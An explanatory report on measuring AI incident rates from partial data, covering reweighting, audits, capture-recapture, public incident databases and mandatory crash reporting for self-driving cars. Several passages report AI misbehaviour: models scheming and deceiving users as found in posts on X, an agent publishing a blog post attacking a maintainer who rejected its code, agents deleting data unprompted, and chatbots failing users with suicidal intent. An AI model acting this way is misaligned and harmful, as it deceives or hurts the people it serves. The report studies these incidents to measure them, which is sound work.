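Higher coverage helps. Meng compared an administrative dataset covering 80% of a population with a survey that sampled 1% and got answers from 60% of those people. The administrative data are more accurate unless the correlation between being included and the value measured is more than about 26 times as large as in the survey. At 50% coverage, the factor falls to 13. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) gives the intuition that a sample of 99% has almost no error even if its selection is somewhat biased. This is true of a candidate's share of the vote, but an estimate of a rate of 1 in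 100,000 can be badly wrong, because all the incidents could be in the missing 1% and the company would report zero.

The observed sessions aren't enough to calculate the correlation, because it describes how they differ from the unobserved ones. Meng could calculate it for the election only because the votes were later counted. An AI company has to get some information about its unobserved sessions instead.

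### Comparing the two parts and reweighting

Even where a contract forbids storing what was said and done in a session, the company may know which customer ran it, with which model version, tools and permissions, and perhaps for what type of task. It can compare these details between the observed and unobserved parts. Suppose the million sessions divide like this:

| Agent's permissions | Observed sessions | Deletions found | Deletions per million | Unobserved sessions |
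|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each command | 500,000 | 1 | 2 | 100,000 |
| The agent runs commands unapproved | 100,000 | 5 | 50 | 300,000 |

Commands ran without approval in 17% of the observed sessions and 75% of the unobserved ones. Deletions are much more frequent without approval, so the observed rate of 10 per million is a poor estimate for the fleet.

Reweighting corrects for the difference by applying each group's observed rate to all of its sessions. The 600,000 sessions with approval would have 1.2 deletions and the 400,000 without would have 20. The fleet rate would then be 21.2 per million, more than double the uncorrected figure. Counting each observed session without approval four times and each one with approval 1.2 times gives the same result.

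The corrected figure is less precise, with a standard error of about 9 per million instead of about 4, because it depends almost entirely on five deletions that each count four times. Dividing the sessions further, by customer and model version, would make the sessions within each group more alike but leave most groups with no deletions. Meng makes the more general criticism that weights should reflect each session's chance of being observed, and those chances aren't known exactly unless someone designed the sampling. Small errors in estimating a low chance can give a few sessions enormous weight.

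Comparison and reweighting can detect a difference only if the company has recorded the characteristic behind it. For example, two customers may have the same settings, but only one may keep a test copy of its database. Reweighting also can't account for banks if all the banking customers forbid storage, because the company then has no banking sessions to give more weight. And if deletions sometimes destroy the log, the observed rate could be too low even when the two parts match on every recorded characteristic.

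### A random audit of the unobserved part

A company can estimate the unobserved rate by examining a random sample of the sessions it normally doesn't see. It could ask customers for one-time access, or have the customers' own staff read the sessions under agreed rules. Suppose auditors read a random 20,000 of the 400,000 unobserved sessions and find no deletions. By the rule of three, the unobserved rate is below 150 per million at 95% confidence, so the fleet rate is below 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 150 = 66 per million. Reading 5% of the unobserved sessions lowers the upper bound from 400,006 per million to 66, and the company doesn't have to assume anything about why those sessions were unobserved.

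If the auditors had found one deletion, the bound would be 101. They would have to read 60,000 sessions and find no deletions to lower the bound to 26, the figure the company previously got by assuming a factor of five.

Epidemiologists use the same design when they add a random sample to voluntary testing. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets conditions for such a sample:

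- people learn of their selection only after voluntary testing has closed, so that one does not influence the other;
- the researchers record negative results as well as positive ones and link them to individuals;
- hardly anyone refuses or is out of reach;
- the test makes no errors, although the paper allows that this could be relaxed.

The timing matters for an AI audit too, because customers may be more careful in sessions they know auditors will read. Refusals are probably the hardest problem. The customers who refuse are the most likely to have something unusual to protect, and if they account for 5% of the unobserved sessions, 20,000 sessions remain unobserved and the worst-case bound for the fleet is back above 20,000 per million.

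Auditors should sample from billing records or another complete list of sessions, not from the surviving logs, because a sample of logs can't include an incident that destroyed its log. In a sample of billed sessions, that incident would show up as a session with no log, which someone can then investigate. Even a complete log may miss harm that appeared only later, outside the session.

### Working backwards from the claim

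If no audit is possible, the company can calculate how different the unobserved part would have to be to make its claim false. This is a sensitivity analysis. With *k* as the ratio of the unobserved rate to the observed rate, the fleet rate in the example is

6 + 4*k* per million

| Unobserved rate ÷ observed rate | Fleet rate per million |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 26 |
| 10 | 46 |
| 23.5 | 100 |

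The claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 is correct for this month only if *k* is below 23.5. For the underlying rate, that threshold drops to about 11 after allowing for chance variation in the count of 6 deletions.

The calculation does not show what *k* is, and a company could choose a range that happens to protect its claim. Publishing the tipping point lets readers decide whether such a ratio is plausible. The difference in permissions already accounts for a *k* of 3.8, since reweighting puts the unobserved rate at 38 per million. Unrecorded differences would have to raise the unobserved rate roughly another threefold for *k* to reach 11. Meng suggests using each state's correlation from the 2016 election as a starting point for judging the 2020 polls. An AI company could similarly use data from earlier months in which an audit later revealed the unobserved rate.

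Sometimes the plausible range is too wide to be worth reporting. When Mengesha and colleagues have to rely on experts to judge how much harm or use there has been, they give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The worst-case range of 6 to 400,006 would exceed that limit, since it spans a factor of about 67,000.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes two such checks for the AI Incident Database, which mostly captures conspicuous events. One is Manski's bounds, which widen as the unreported share grows. The other is the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain an observed association. If harm appears twice as often with highly automated systems, a hidden cause could explain the whole difference only if it were linked to both high automation and harm, each by a risk ratio of at least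 2 + √(2 × 1) = 3.4. The E-value is a weak safeguard against uneven reporting, because if journalists cover incidents in highly automated systems twice as often as others, that alone produces an apparent ratio of 2.

### Estimating what no list contains

Outsiders rarely have counts of sessions, so they usually work from lists of incidents. Capture–recapture estimates the number of unreported cases from the overlap between lists. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then checking how many animals in a later catch were marked.

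Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 incidents are on both. The list of 60 therefore contains 30% of the incidents on the other list. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there must be 60/0.3 = 200 in total. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give a less biased version, the Chapman estimator:

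(60 + 1) × (40 + 1)/(12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 191

The two lists name 88 different incidents between them, and about 103 more are on neither, for an estimated total of 191. The standard error of that total is 38, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 120 to 265.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which applied the method to two medical databases, lists the method's assumptions: the population is closed, researchers can match cases between the databases, neither database relies on the other, and every case has the same chance of appearing in each. Even matching is hard for AI incidents, because databases differ in what they count as one incident.

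The most serious difficulty is the assumption that the lists are independent. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, show how much this assumption affects the estimate. They measure dependence by an odds ratio, which is the odds that an incident on the first list is also on the second, divided by the odds that an incident not on the first list is on the second. In the example, 12 incidents are on both lists, 48 are only on the longer one and 28 are only on the shorter one, so the number on neither is the odds ratio × 48 × 28/12.

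| Odds ratio | Incidents on neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 | 144 |
| 1 (independent) | 112 | 200 |
| 3 | 336 | 424 |
| 5 | 560 | 648 |

Every row is compatible with the same 88 recorded incidents. Sun and colleagues propose choosing a believable range for the odds ratio and reporting the resulting range of totals, which turns capture–recapture into a form of sensitivity analysis.

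For AI incidents, the odds ratio is probably well above 1. Mengesha and colleagues describe both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor as aggregators of news reports, so an incident that newspapers ignore will probably be missing from both. In an extreme case, all 40 incidents on the shorter list are also among the 60 on the longer one because both lists drew on the same articles. The Chapman estimator then gives a total of 60, as if every incident had reached the news. *Novel Approaches for Estimating Female Sex Worker Population Size* describes a similar problem in a study in South Sudan. Women whom volunteers had already met might be easier to find again, so the study's samples were expected to overlap too much, which would make its estimate too low.

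Lists can depend on each other even if they use different sources. Sun and colleagues cite cancer registries, where death certificates and hospital records both tend to include the more severe cases. A company that compares its classifier's findings with user complaints may have the same problem, because both would pick up a deleted database and miss a well-concealed action.

The estimated total can also be too high. This happens if one database mainly follows English-language news and another Chinese-language news, because they will share few incidents. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) discusses a weaker assumption that could help, under which two lists need to be independent only among cases with the same known characteristics. Researchers could then make a separate estimate for each language, but they would still need some pair of lists to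 be independent within each language group.

With only two lists, no test can reveal dependence, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes. With three or more, researchers can model some of it. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used a model that accounts for shared causes of reporting, such as the severity of a shipwreck. It estimated that the records contain 53% to 72% of fatal incidents but 62% to 81% of deaths, because larger disasters are more likely to be reported. According to the paper, some dependence may remain, and the database may name only the first few sources for an incident, which would make the overlap look too small and the estimate too large.

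Modelling the dependence between two lists cannot help if one contains the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) merges aviation accident records from 128 sources. The paper abandoned a plan to use capture–recapture to estimate how many accidents its corpus and two global compilations had all missed, because the corpus already includes both compilations and the comparison would have measured part of the corpus against itself. It adds that a statistical model of dependence can't make a list independent of a corpus that contains it. The same objection applies to any AI incident database that imports records from another.

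Drawing one of the lists at random makes the two independent by design. Doerfler and colleagues use this to estimate cancer recurrences in Atlanta, combining official recurrence reports with a review of the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients. For a fleet of a million sessions, suppose user complaints have revealed 60 incidents. Reviewers then read a random 10% of all sessions and find 9 incidents, of which 4 are among the complaints and 5 are new. Each new incident stands for ten, because the reviewers had a 10% chance of picking it:

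60 + 5/0.1 = 110

The standard error is about 21. The estimate is valid no matter how unrepresentative the complaints are, as long as they are genuine and the reviewers miss nothing. But the reviewers need access to every session in the fleet, and they must read 100,000 sessions to find those 9 incidents.

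## Public databases built from news and volunteers

The two best-known public lists of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both take most of their cases from the news, which makes some kinds of incident far more likely to appear than others.

### How the two databases collect cases

Contributors send articles to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit stories they happen to read, while some search for cases with keyword alerts or use translation tools to cover other languages.

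The OECD monitor is largely automatic. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models label each cluster as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. The software works in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the first reports can be counted as a second incident.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
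|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | An event in which an AI system's development, use or failure leads to one of a set list of harms |
| Where cases come from | Mostly news articles, plus some papers, legal filings and social media posts | Clusters of news articles |
| Who or what sorts them | Human editors | Language models |
| Total in mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

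The OECD monitor has also grown about ten times as fast as the AI Incident Database. The Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives the monitor's average as about 330 new reports a month, at a time when the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents in total. In a review for the AI Incident Database, Atherton (2025) reported 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, or about 34 a month. Some of those events had surfaced late or had waited to be added, so an entry's date is a poor guide to when the harm occurred.

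Duplicates and a broad reading of what an incident is account for some of the tenfold difference in entries, so the difference in coverage isn't necessarily tenfold. The OECD monitor lists about 850 planned job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident, on the grounds that greater use of AI contributed to them. The monitor can also undercount, because one entry can cover many cases. A single OECD entry covers nearly 700 cases of disobedient chatbots, and another, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers more than 300 incidents from a single month. Together they cover about a thousand cases but add only two entries to the total, while the Qantas job cuts add one.

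### One deleted database and six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters an event must pass through to reach a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. For example, suppose the invented company's coding agent deletes the booking records of a small hotel in Portugal.

The hotel's staff first have to notice that bookings are missing (detection). They then have to work out that the agent deleted them (attribution), though a colleague's mistake or a failed backup would look much the same. Someone also has to record what happened, and the record has to survive (recording), which it won't if the only log was on the server the agent wiped.

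Next, the record has to reach someone who will report it (disclosure). The hotel may not want its guests to know, and the company that sells the agent has little reason to publicise the case. If the owner complains to a local newspaper and it prints the story in Portuguese, a contributor to the AI Incident Database still has to come across it, or the OECD's news platform has to include it (capture). Finally, the story has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope). Some collections also set a standard of evidence. Kumar and colleagues kept 52 leads out of their registry of agent incidents because they couldn't retrieve a source that supported them.

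The losses multiply. If half of all events passed each filter, only 1 in 64 would reach the database.

Lack of disclosure seems to be one of the bigger reasons incidents are missing from these databases. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents and concluded that AI developers and users report too little.

To get more information from the companies involved, editors of the AI Incident Database have used a tag since 2023 for official responses from a system's developer or operator. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reviewed all 163 reports with this tag and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Most recorded the reactions of victims and legislators, or a quote that a journalist had obtained from the company. In the few official responses, companies promised to improve but did not explain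 what they had learned or would change. Legal reporting duties can make some companies disclose more, but only about the incidents the law covers.

### Which incidents get through

Richards and colleagues analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. They warn that these are not a complete or representative set of AI harms, and they avoid claims about AI incidents in general. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events. Only a small fraction of the stories they publish reaches the database, and nearly all of those are in English.

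Sudden harm with an identifiable victim is the easiest to report. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a US chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. The credit-scoring model may harm many more people, but each sees only a rejected application. The company may eventually replace the model without anyone having noticed the pattern.

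Well-known products also attract attention. Richards and colleagues found that a large technology company had built or operated the system in 35% of the incidents, and 41 incidents were Tesla crashes. Part of the reason is surely that these companies have so many users. But a Tesla crash is also a better news story than a crash involving a little-known brand, and the database doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

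A few people's interests can also shape the list. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit a single report, a handful have submitted hundreds, and the most active are current or former editors. Seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, which police use to locate gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this reflects the choices of a small team of editors. The number of articles attached to an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, doesn't measure media interest. According to Richards and colleagues, one prolific submitter stopped adding articles when new ones had nothing to add or when time ran out.

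Drawing on more kinds of sources helps less than one might expect. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 channels, including security advisories, court records and academic demonstrations, but a single research website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted. None of those 75 involved realised harm. The mix of sources can also create misleading patterns. Among the 336 records, the share with realised harm was 8% for simple assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents. However, most of the records about assistants came from researchers who reported a weakness before anyone was hurt, while many of those about autonomous agents came from accidents and attacks. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the whole registry the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. That adjustment is shaky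 because some of its cells contain only one or two records, but it shows that the original gap is weak evidence that autonomy makes agents more dangerous.

### Misbehaviour posted on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, argue that databases built from news are too slow and miss technical failures in which nobody dies. For *Scheming in the wild* they skipped the journalists and searched X for users' own evidence. Their search required a post to mention AI, to contain a word linked to scheming or to shock, and to include an image or a link to a shared chat. The results went through several stages:

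| Stage | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 for agreement with the consensus of two human experts, who scored 0.70 for agreement with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is a good result, but the researchers had picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only about 1 post in 200 passed in the full collection. If the model wrongly passed just 0.25% of the unsuitable posts, it would produce about 456 false reports, or half of the 895. A test of 52 posts can't rule out an error rate that low. Even if all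 52 had been unsuitable and the model had rejected every one, the rule of three would put the error rate only below about 6%. Having experts read a random 200 of the 698 incidents would give a much better estimate of how many are genuine.

The researchers told the model to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error unless scheming was more plausible. This caution probably removed many false reports and some real ones, but the researchers did not measure how many real cases the search terms and both models missed.

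Searching X for incidents avoids relying on journalists and volunteer editors, but it relies on users to post about them. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the Centre's Loss of Control Observatory, which also relies on posts on X, had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026. Software developers posted most of them, and the Observatory believes that it undercounts. The method is also weakest for the behaviour that most worries its designers, because users can only post about deception they have noticed. In several of the paper's examples, the model admitted what it had done when the user confronted it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear cases of models giving a false account of their own reasoning, and suggest that these may be too subtle to notice outside an experiment.

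The Observatory counted over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's total. The earlier paper had already counted 319 in the month to 12 March, so if the method stayed the same, the count fell by roughly half between March and June before it recovered. A steady rise in misbehaviour wouldn't produce that pattern, but bursts of interest among developers on X or the release of a popular new agent might.

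### From 12 database entries to 4 million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues show how far a database count can fall below an estimate of the total. They ask how many conversations a year involve a US user seeking support from a chatbot that encourages, or fails to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, of which 6 described individual people. The OECD monitor had 8 for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only 1 and 3 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and stories about many cases at once.

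To estimate the total, they first estimated exposure, which here means the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025.
2. About 18% of them were in the US. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms fell from about 75% to 60% over the period, and dividing by that share extends the figure to other chatbots. The result is 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
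3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That gives about 51,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.
4. Added up, this comes to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

They then applied failure rates derived from OpenAI's tests, assuming that 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update. This gives 2.4 million failed conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

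A conversation counts towards the 4 million if the chatbot replied badly, whether or not the user came to harm, while newspapers mostly report deaths, injuries and lawsuits. The ratio of the 4 million to the six individual cases therefore isn't an estimate of how many deaths go unreported.

Between the two years, harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the failure rate per conversation fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "mitigating" if exposure is growing but harm per unit of exposure is not, and "escalating" if both are growing. To allow for error, they assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew random values from roughly those ranges. This gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The weights depend on the error factors, which the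 researchers describe as rough estimates, so 58.6% is not a measured probability that chatbots became safer.

Yearly totals also don't show when the change happened. Repeating the calculation by month shows failed conversations falling from more than 600,000 in July 2025 to fewer than 150,000 in December, even though the total for 2025 is higher than for 2024. The paper acknowledges that its method can't detect a reversal within a period.

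### Failure rates from difficult conversations

The estimated number of users has little effect on the conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation. The same estimate of conversations is used to calculate both harm and exposure, so most errors in it cancel. The failure rate fell from 60% to 33% because OpenAI's test results improved. OpenAI measured those results on what it called "challenging" conversations about self-harm and suicide, but Mengesha and colleagues apply them to every conversation in which a user shows signs of suicidal intent.

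The table shows what happens if ordinary conversations go wrong less often than the difficult ones.

| Failure rate in ordinary conversations | Failed in 2024 | Failed in 2025 | Change in failures per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in difficult conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | −44% |
| Always a tenth of that rate | 240,000 | 400,000 | −44% |
| 3% throughout | 120,000 | 360,000 | none |

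In the second row, the totals are ten times smaller but the trend is the same, because a constant ratio between ordinary and difficult conversations cancels out. In the third row, the improvement disappears. This could happen if OpenAI had trained its newer models mainly on difficult cases, while the failure rate in ordinary conversations was low and hardly changed.

The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore the weakest part of the estimate. They are probably too high, since developers choose difficult conversations to expose failures. For some users, though, the estimate could be too low, because models can get worse over very long conversations, and several of the publicised suicides followed thousands of messages. The decline per conversation is more believable. Failures on difficult cases fell from 60% to 8%, and it would be surprising if ordinary cases hadn't improved at all, although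 how much they improved is unknown.

The researchers also assume that the 0.15%, which comes from one moment in late 2025, holds across two years in which the kinds of people who use chatbots may have changed. They apply OpenAI's failure rates to every other company's products, too. Character.AI, whose chatbots play personas and are popular with teenagers, may have had quite different rates, and teenagers feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases. To settle these questions, companies would have to draw random samples of real conversations about self-harm from each period and have the same people grade them all.

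### Whether trends survive the bias

Santoro's objection to raw counts applies to the self-harm example, because the count alone doesn't show how much use grew. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold in a year when the estimated number of relevant conversations tripled.

But dividing by the number of conversations doesn't correct a biased count of incidents. Two entries in 4 million conversations is 0.5 per million, and 12 in 12 million is 1 per million, so the risk appears to have doubled. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that it instead fell by almost half. If their estimate is right, the apparent doubling comes from a change in which cases reached the database.

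They argue that trends are more robust than totals because a stable bias cancels out in a comparison between two periods. The argument is correct as far as it goes:

growth in recorded incidents = growth in actual incidents × growth in the share recorded

The last factor is 1 if the share is stable, but the share depends on all six filters. If the pass rate at each filter rises from 50% to 60%, the share that reaches the database triples, from 1.6% to 4.7%, even if AI systems fail no more often. By the paper's figures, the database recorded 0.8 entries per million failed conversations in 2024 and 3 per million in 2025. Counting only individual cases reduces that rise to a factor of about 1.8, and some of it could be chance because there are so few cases. Still, these figures give no evidence that the bias was stable. Mengesha and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by using database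 counts only as a minimum and taking their trend from other data. But those data need the same stability. For example, the trend relies on an assumed constant ratio between difficult and ordinary conversations.

Where the law requires companies to report every case, as California does for collisions of self-driving test cars, researchers could check each year what share of those cases also appears in the news databases. If that share barely changed, they would have some reason to trust news-based trends for that kind of incident. It would be little evidence about trends in incidents involving self-harm or deleted files, which journalists find out about in other ways.

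A third view is that people should use these databases mainly to learn from individual cases. On the AI Incident Database's blog, Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton argued in August 2026 that incident data becomes more valuable when people use it to prevent similar incidents. This use doesn't require a representative sample or a denominator. Kumar and colleagues, for example, compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. They found that in every test an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, while 92 failures in the registry involved no attacker, such as an agent that ran a destructive command on its own. An agent could therefore pass all 1,054 tests and still delete a customer's files. A handful of verified cases would be enough to reveal that gap, even if many others went unreported.

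Learning from a case requires detail that news stories often lack. For 390 of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources contain nothing about how the agent's safeguards performed. Richards and colleagues accept that the AI Incident Database hasn't achieved its original aim of teaching engineers to avoid technical failures, as aviation databases do. They use it instead to study how companies, victims and lawmakers respond. They cite a fatal self-driving car crash as a case that did yield technical lessons. A researcher identified 24 sources of risk in it, largely because official investigators had published their findings.

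The highest-scoring case in *Scheming in the wild* is unusually well documented. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post that attacked him by name. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not tell it to do anything like this. Developers can use these records to look for the same weakness in their own agents, even without knowing how common it is.

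## Mandatory reports on vehicles, medical devices and AI models

When reporting is legally required, companies can't choose to keep quiet about incidents they know of. Incidents can still go unreported if the company doesn't notice them or they don't meet the law's definition. Cars are the best case for judging how much mandatory reporting improves the record, because odometers record distance driven, police keep separate crash records, and human drivers provide a benchmark.

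### What companies must report about crashes

Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes that involve automation. Its Standing General Order applies only to the companies it names, currently 106, and covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving, at least under some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

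A crash is reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a system that hands control back at the last moment doesn't escape the count. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these thresholds:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
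| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly report | No report |

The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice, which includes unverified allegations in complaints, lawsuits and news stories. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. Incidents are reported much faster this way than by collecting news. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for the autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database.

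The thresholds in the table took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had to report even trivial damage by automated cars, such as an undercarriage that scraped the ground on the way into a car park. The older rule also covered Level 2 crashes that ended in a tow-away, according to a summary by the law firm Honigman, *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. In cases where two companies once had to report the same crash, usually only one now does. All three changes lower the number of reports, so a graph spanning June 2025 could show a drop even if the cars crashed just as often.

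The amendment also ended a rule that required companies to file a report every month, even when they had no new information. Under that rule, a company that had no crashes in a month signed a report saying so, and could be fined for falsifying it. Now a month without reports could mean either that the company had no crashes or that it failed to report them.

### Why NHTSA doesn't collect mileage

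On its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns against using crash counts to rank companies. Companies don't have to state how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so the company with the most crashes may have driven the most miles. Companies also differ in how much data their cars record and transmit, and NHTSA cautions that the data "should not be assumed to be statistically representative of all crashes."

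When NHTSA asked for comments in 2026 on extending the order, it received fourteen, and some raised the missing mileage. NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects and says it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Investigators can still ask a company for its mileage once a crash has caught their attention. NHTSA also rejected proposals to have someone verify each report first, because this would delay the warning, and to include near misses, because this would add to companies' work.

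This design is reasonable for finding defects, because one report of a car that didn't stop for a school bus can justify an investigation, however many miles the car has driven. But the order is also the only national source of data on self-driving car crashes, so researchers who want a crash rate have to start from reports that NHTSA collected for another purpose.

NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It defends the 30-second window partly by arguing that a change would make trends harder to compare with those under earlier versions of the order. That is a good argument, though the new damage threshold has already made trends in minor crashes harder to compare.

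### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which compares Waymo's cars with human drivers. Before the researchers could use the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, they had to delete hundreds of duplicates. They then removed about a quarter of the remaining reports because the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or there had been no actual crash. This left 736 crashes.

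Most of the crashes in the 736 reports were too minor for a human driver to report to the police. The researchers therefore used each crash's description to decide whether to count it. They counted crashes in which an airbag deployed and excluded those in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. This left 159 crashes, or 22%, of which 89 involved Waymo cars, including 64 without a human driver. Comparing all 736 reports with police statistics would have overstated the number of comparable crashes more than fourfold.

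Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period, so they had about 1.3 crashes per million miles. IIHS found that this was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, which implies that human drivers would have had about 4 crashes per million miles, or 200 over the same distance.

Allowing for chance, the 68% reduction could be anywhere from 59% to 75%, a fairly narrow range, since by the Poisson method a count of 64 crashes is compatible with an expected number between 49 and 82. Misjudged crashes are a bigger worry, because deciding which crashes a person would report is subjective. But Waymo's cars would be no safer than human drivers only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 136 driverless crashes, twice as many as they included, or if the cars had driven 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

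Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, but on a small sample. The overall figure therefore depends on how much Waymo drove in each city.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two further limits. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways in those years, so the 50 million miles contain no evidence about freeway crashes, which make up 22% of human drivers' police-recorded crashes. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so some of the 81% reduction in injury crashes per mile that IIHS found comes from having fewer people in the cars rather than from better driving. The figure for all crashes is less affected.

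### Correcting for unreported crashes and for location

Records of human drivers' crashes are far less complete than Waymo's. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Researchers can deal with this by removing minor crashes from the automated-vehicle data, as IIHS did, or by adding the unreported crashes to the human-driver data.

Correcting for unrecorded human crashes makes a considerable difference. Suppose the police record 2 injury crashes per million miles by human drivers, and an automated fleet has 1. The fleet's crash rate looks 50% lower. If a third of human injury crashes go unrecorded, the true human rate is 3, and the fleet's rate is 67% lower. But the correction depends on a national average, and drivers in one city may report more or less of their crashes than that.

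Location can distort the comparison just as much. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and 90% of driving in the county is suburban. The county's average is then 2.4. An automated fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown and crashes 3 times per million miles looks 25% worse than that average. But human drivers with the same mix of roads would have crashed 5.2 times per million miles, so the fleet is 42% better. Researchers correct the benchmark here with the same reweighting that corrects a company's observed sessions for the permissions its agent had.

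Waymo's own researchers made the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. It matches the human benchmark to the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo operated, and divides the crashes into eleven groups. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%).

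Waymo employees wrote one of the two studies of the company's cars, which makes the IIHS result valuable. But both studies take their crash data from the reports Waymo files with NHTSA and their mileage from figures Waymo publishes voluntarily, so a mistake in either source would affect both studies.

Insurance claims are a more independent check, because the person who was hit has a financial reason to come forward. This makes a collision much harder for a company to hide from the other driver's insurer than from NHTSA. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes by automated driving systems (ADS), describes 2024 work by Di Lillo and colleagues, who compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same postcodes. They also found substantial reductions for Waymo.

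*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, so it needs no mileage data. It calculates results under both a low and a high assumption about which crashes the police would have recorded. If one type of crash falls by more than crashes overall, it makes up a smaller share of those that remain. In the IIHS data, for example, single-vehicle crashes fell by 85% and all crashes by 68%, so the single-vehicle share for driverless cars is 0.15/0.32, or just under half, of the share for human drivers.

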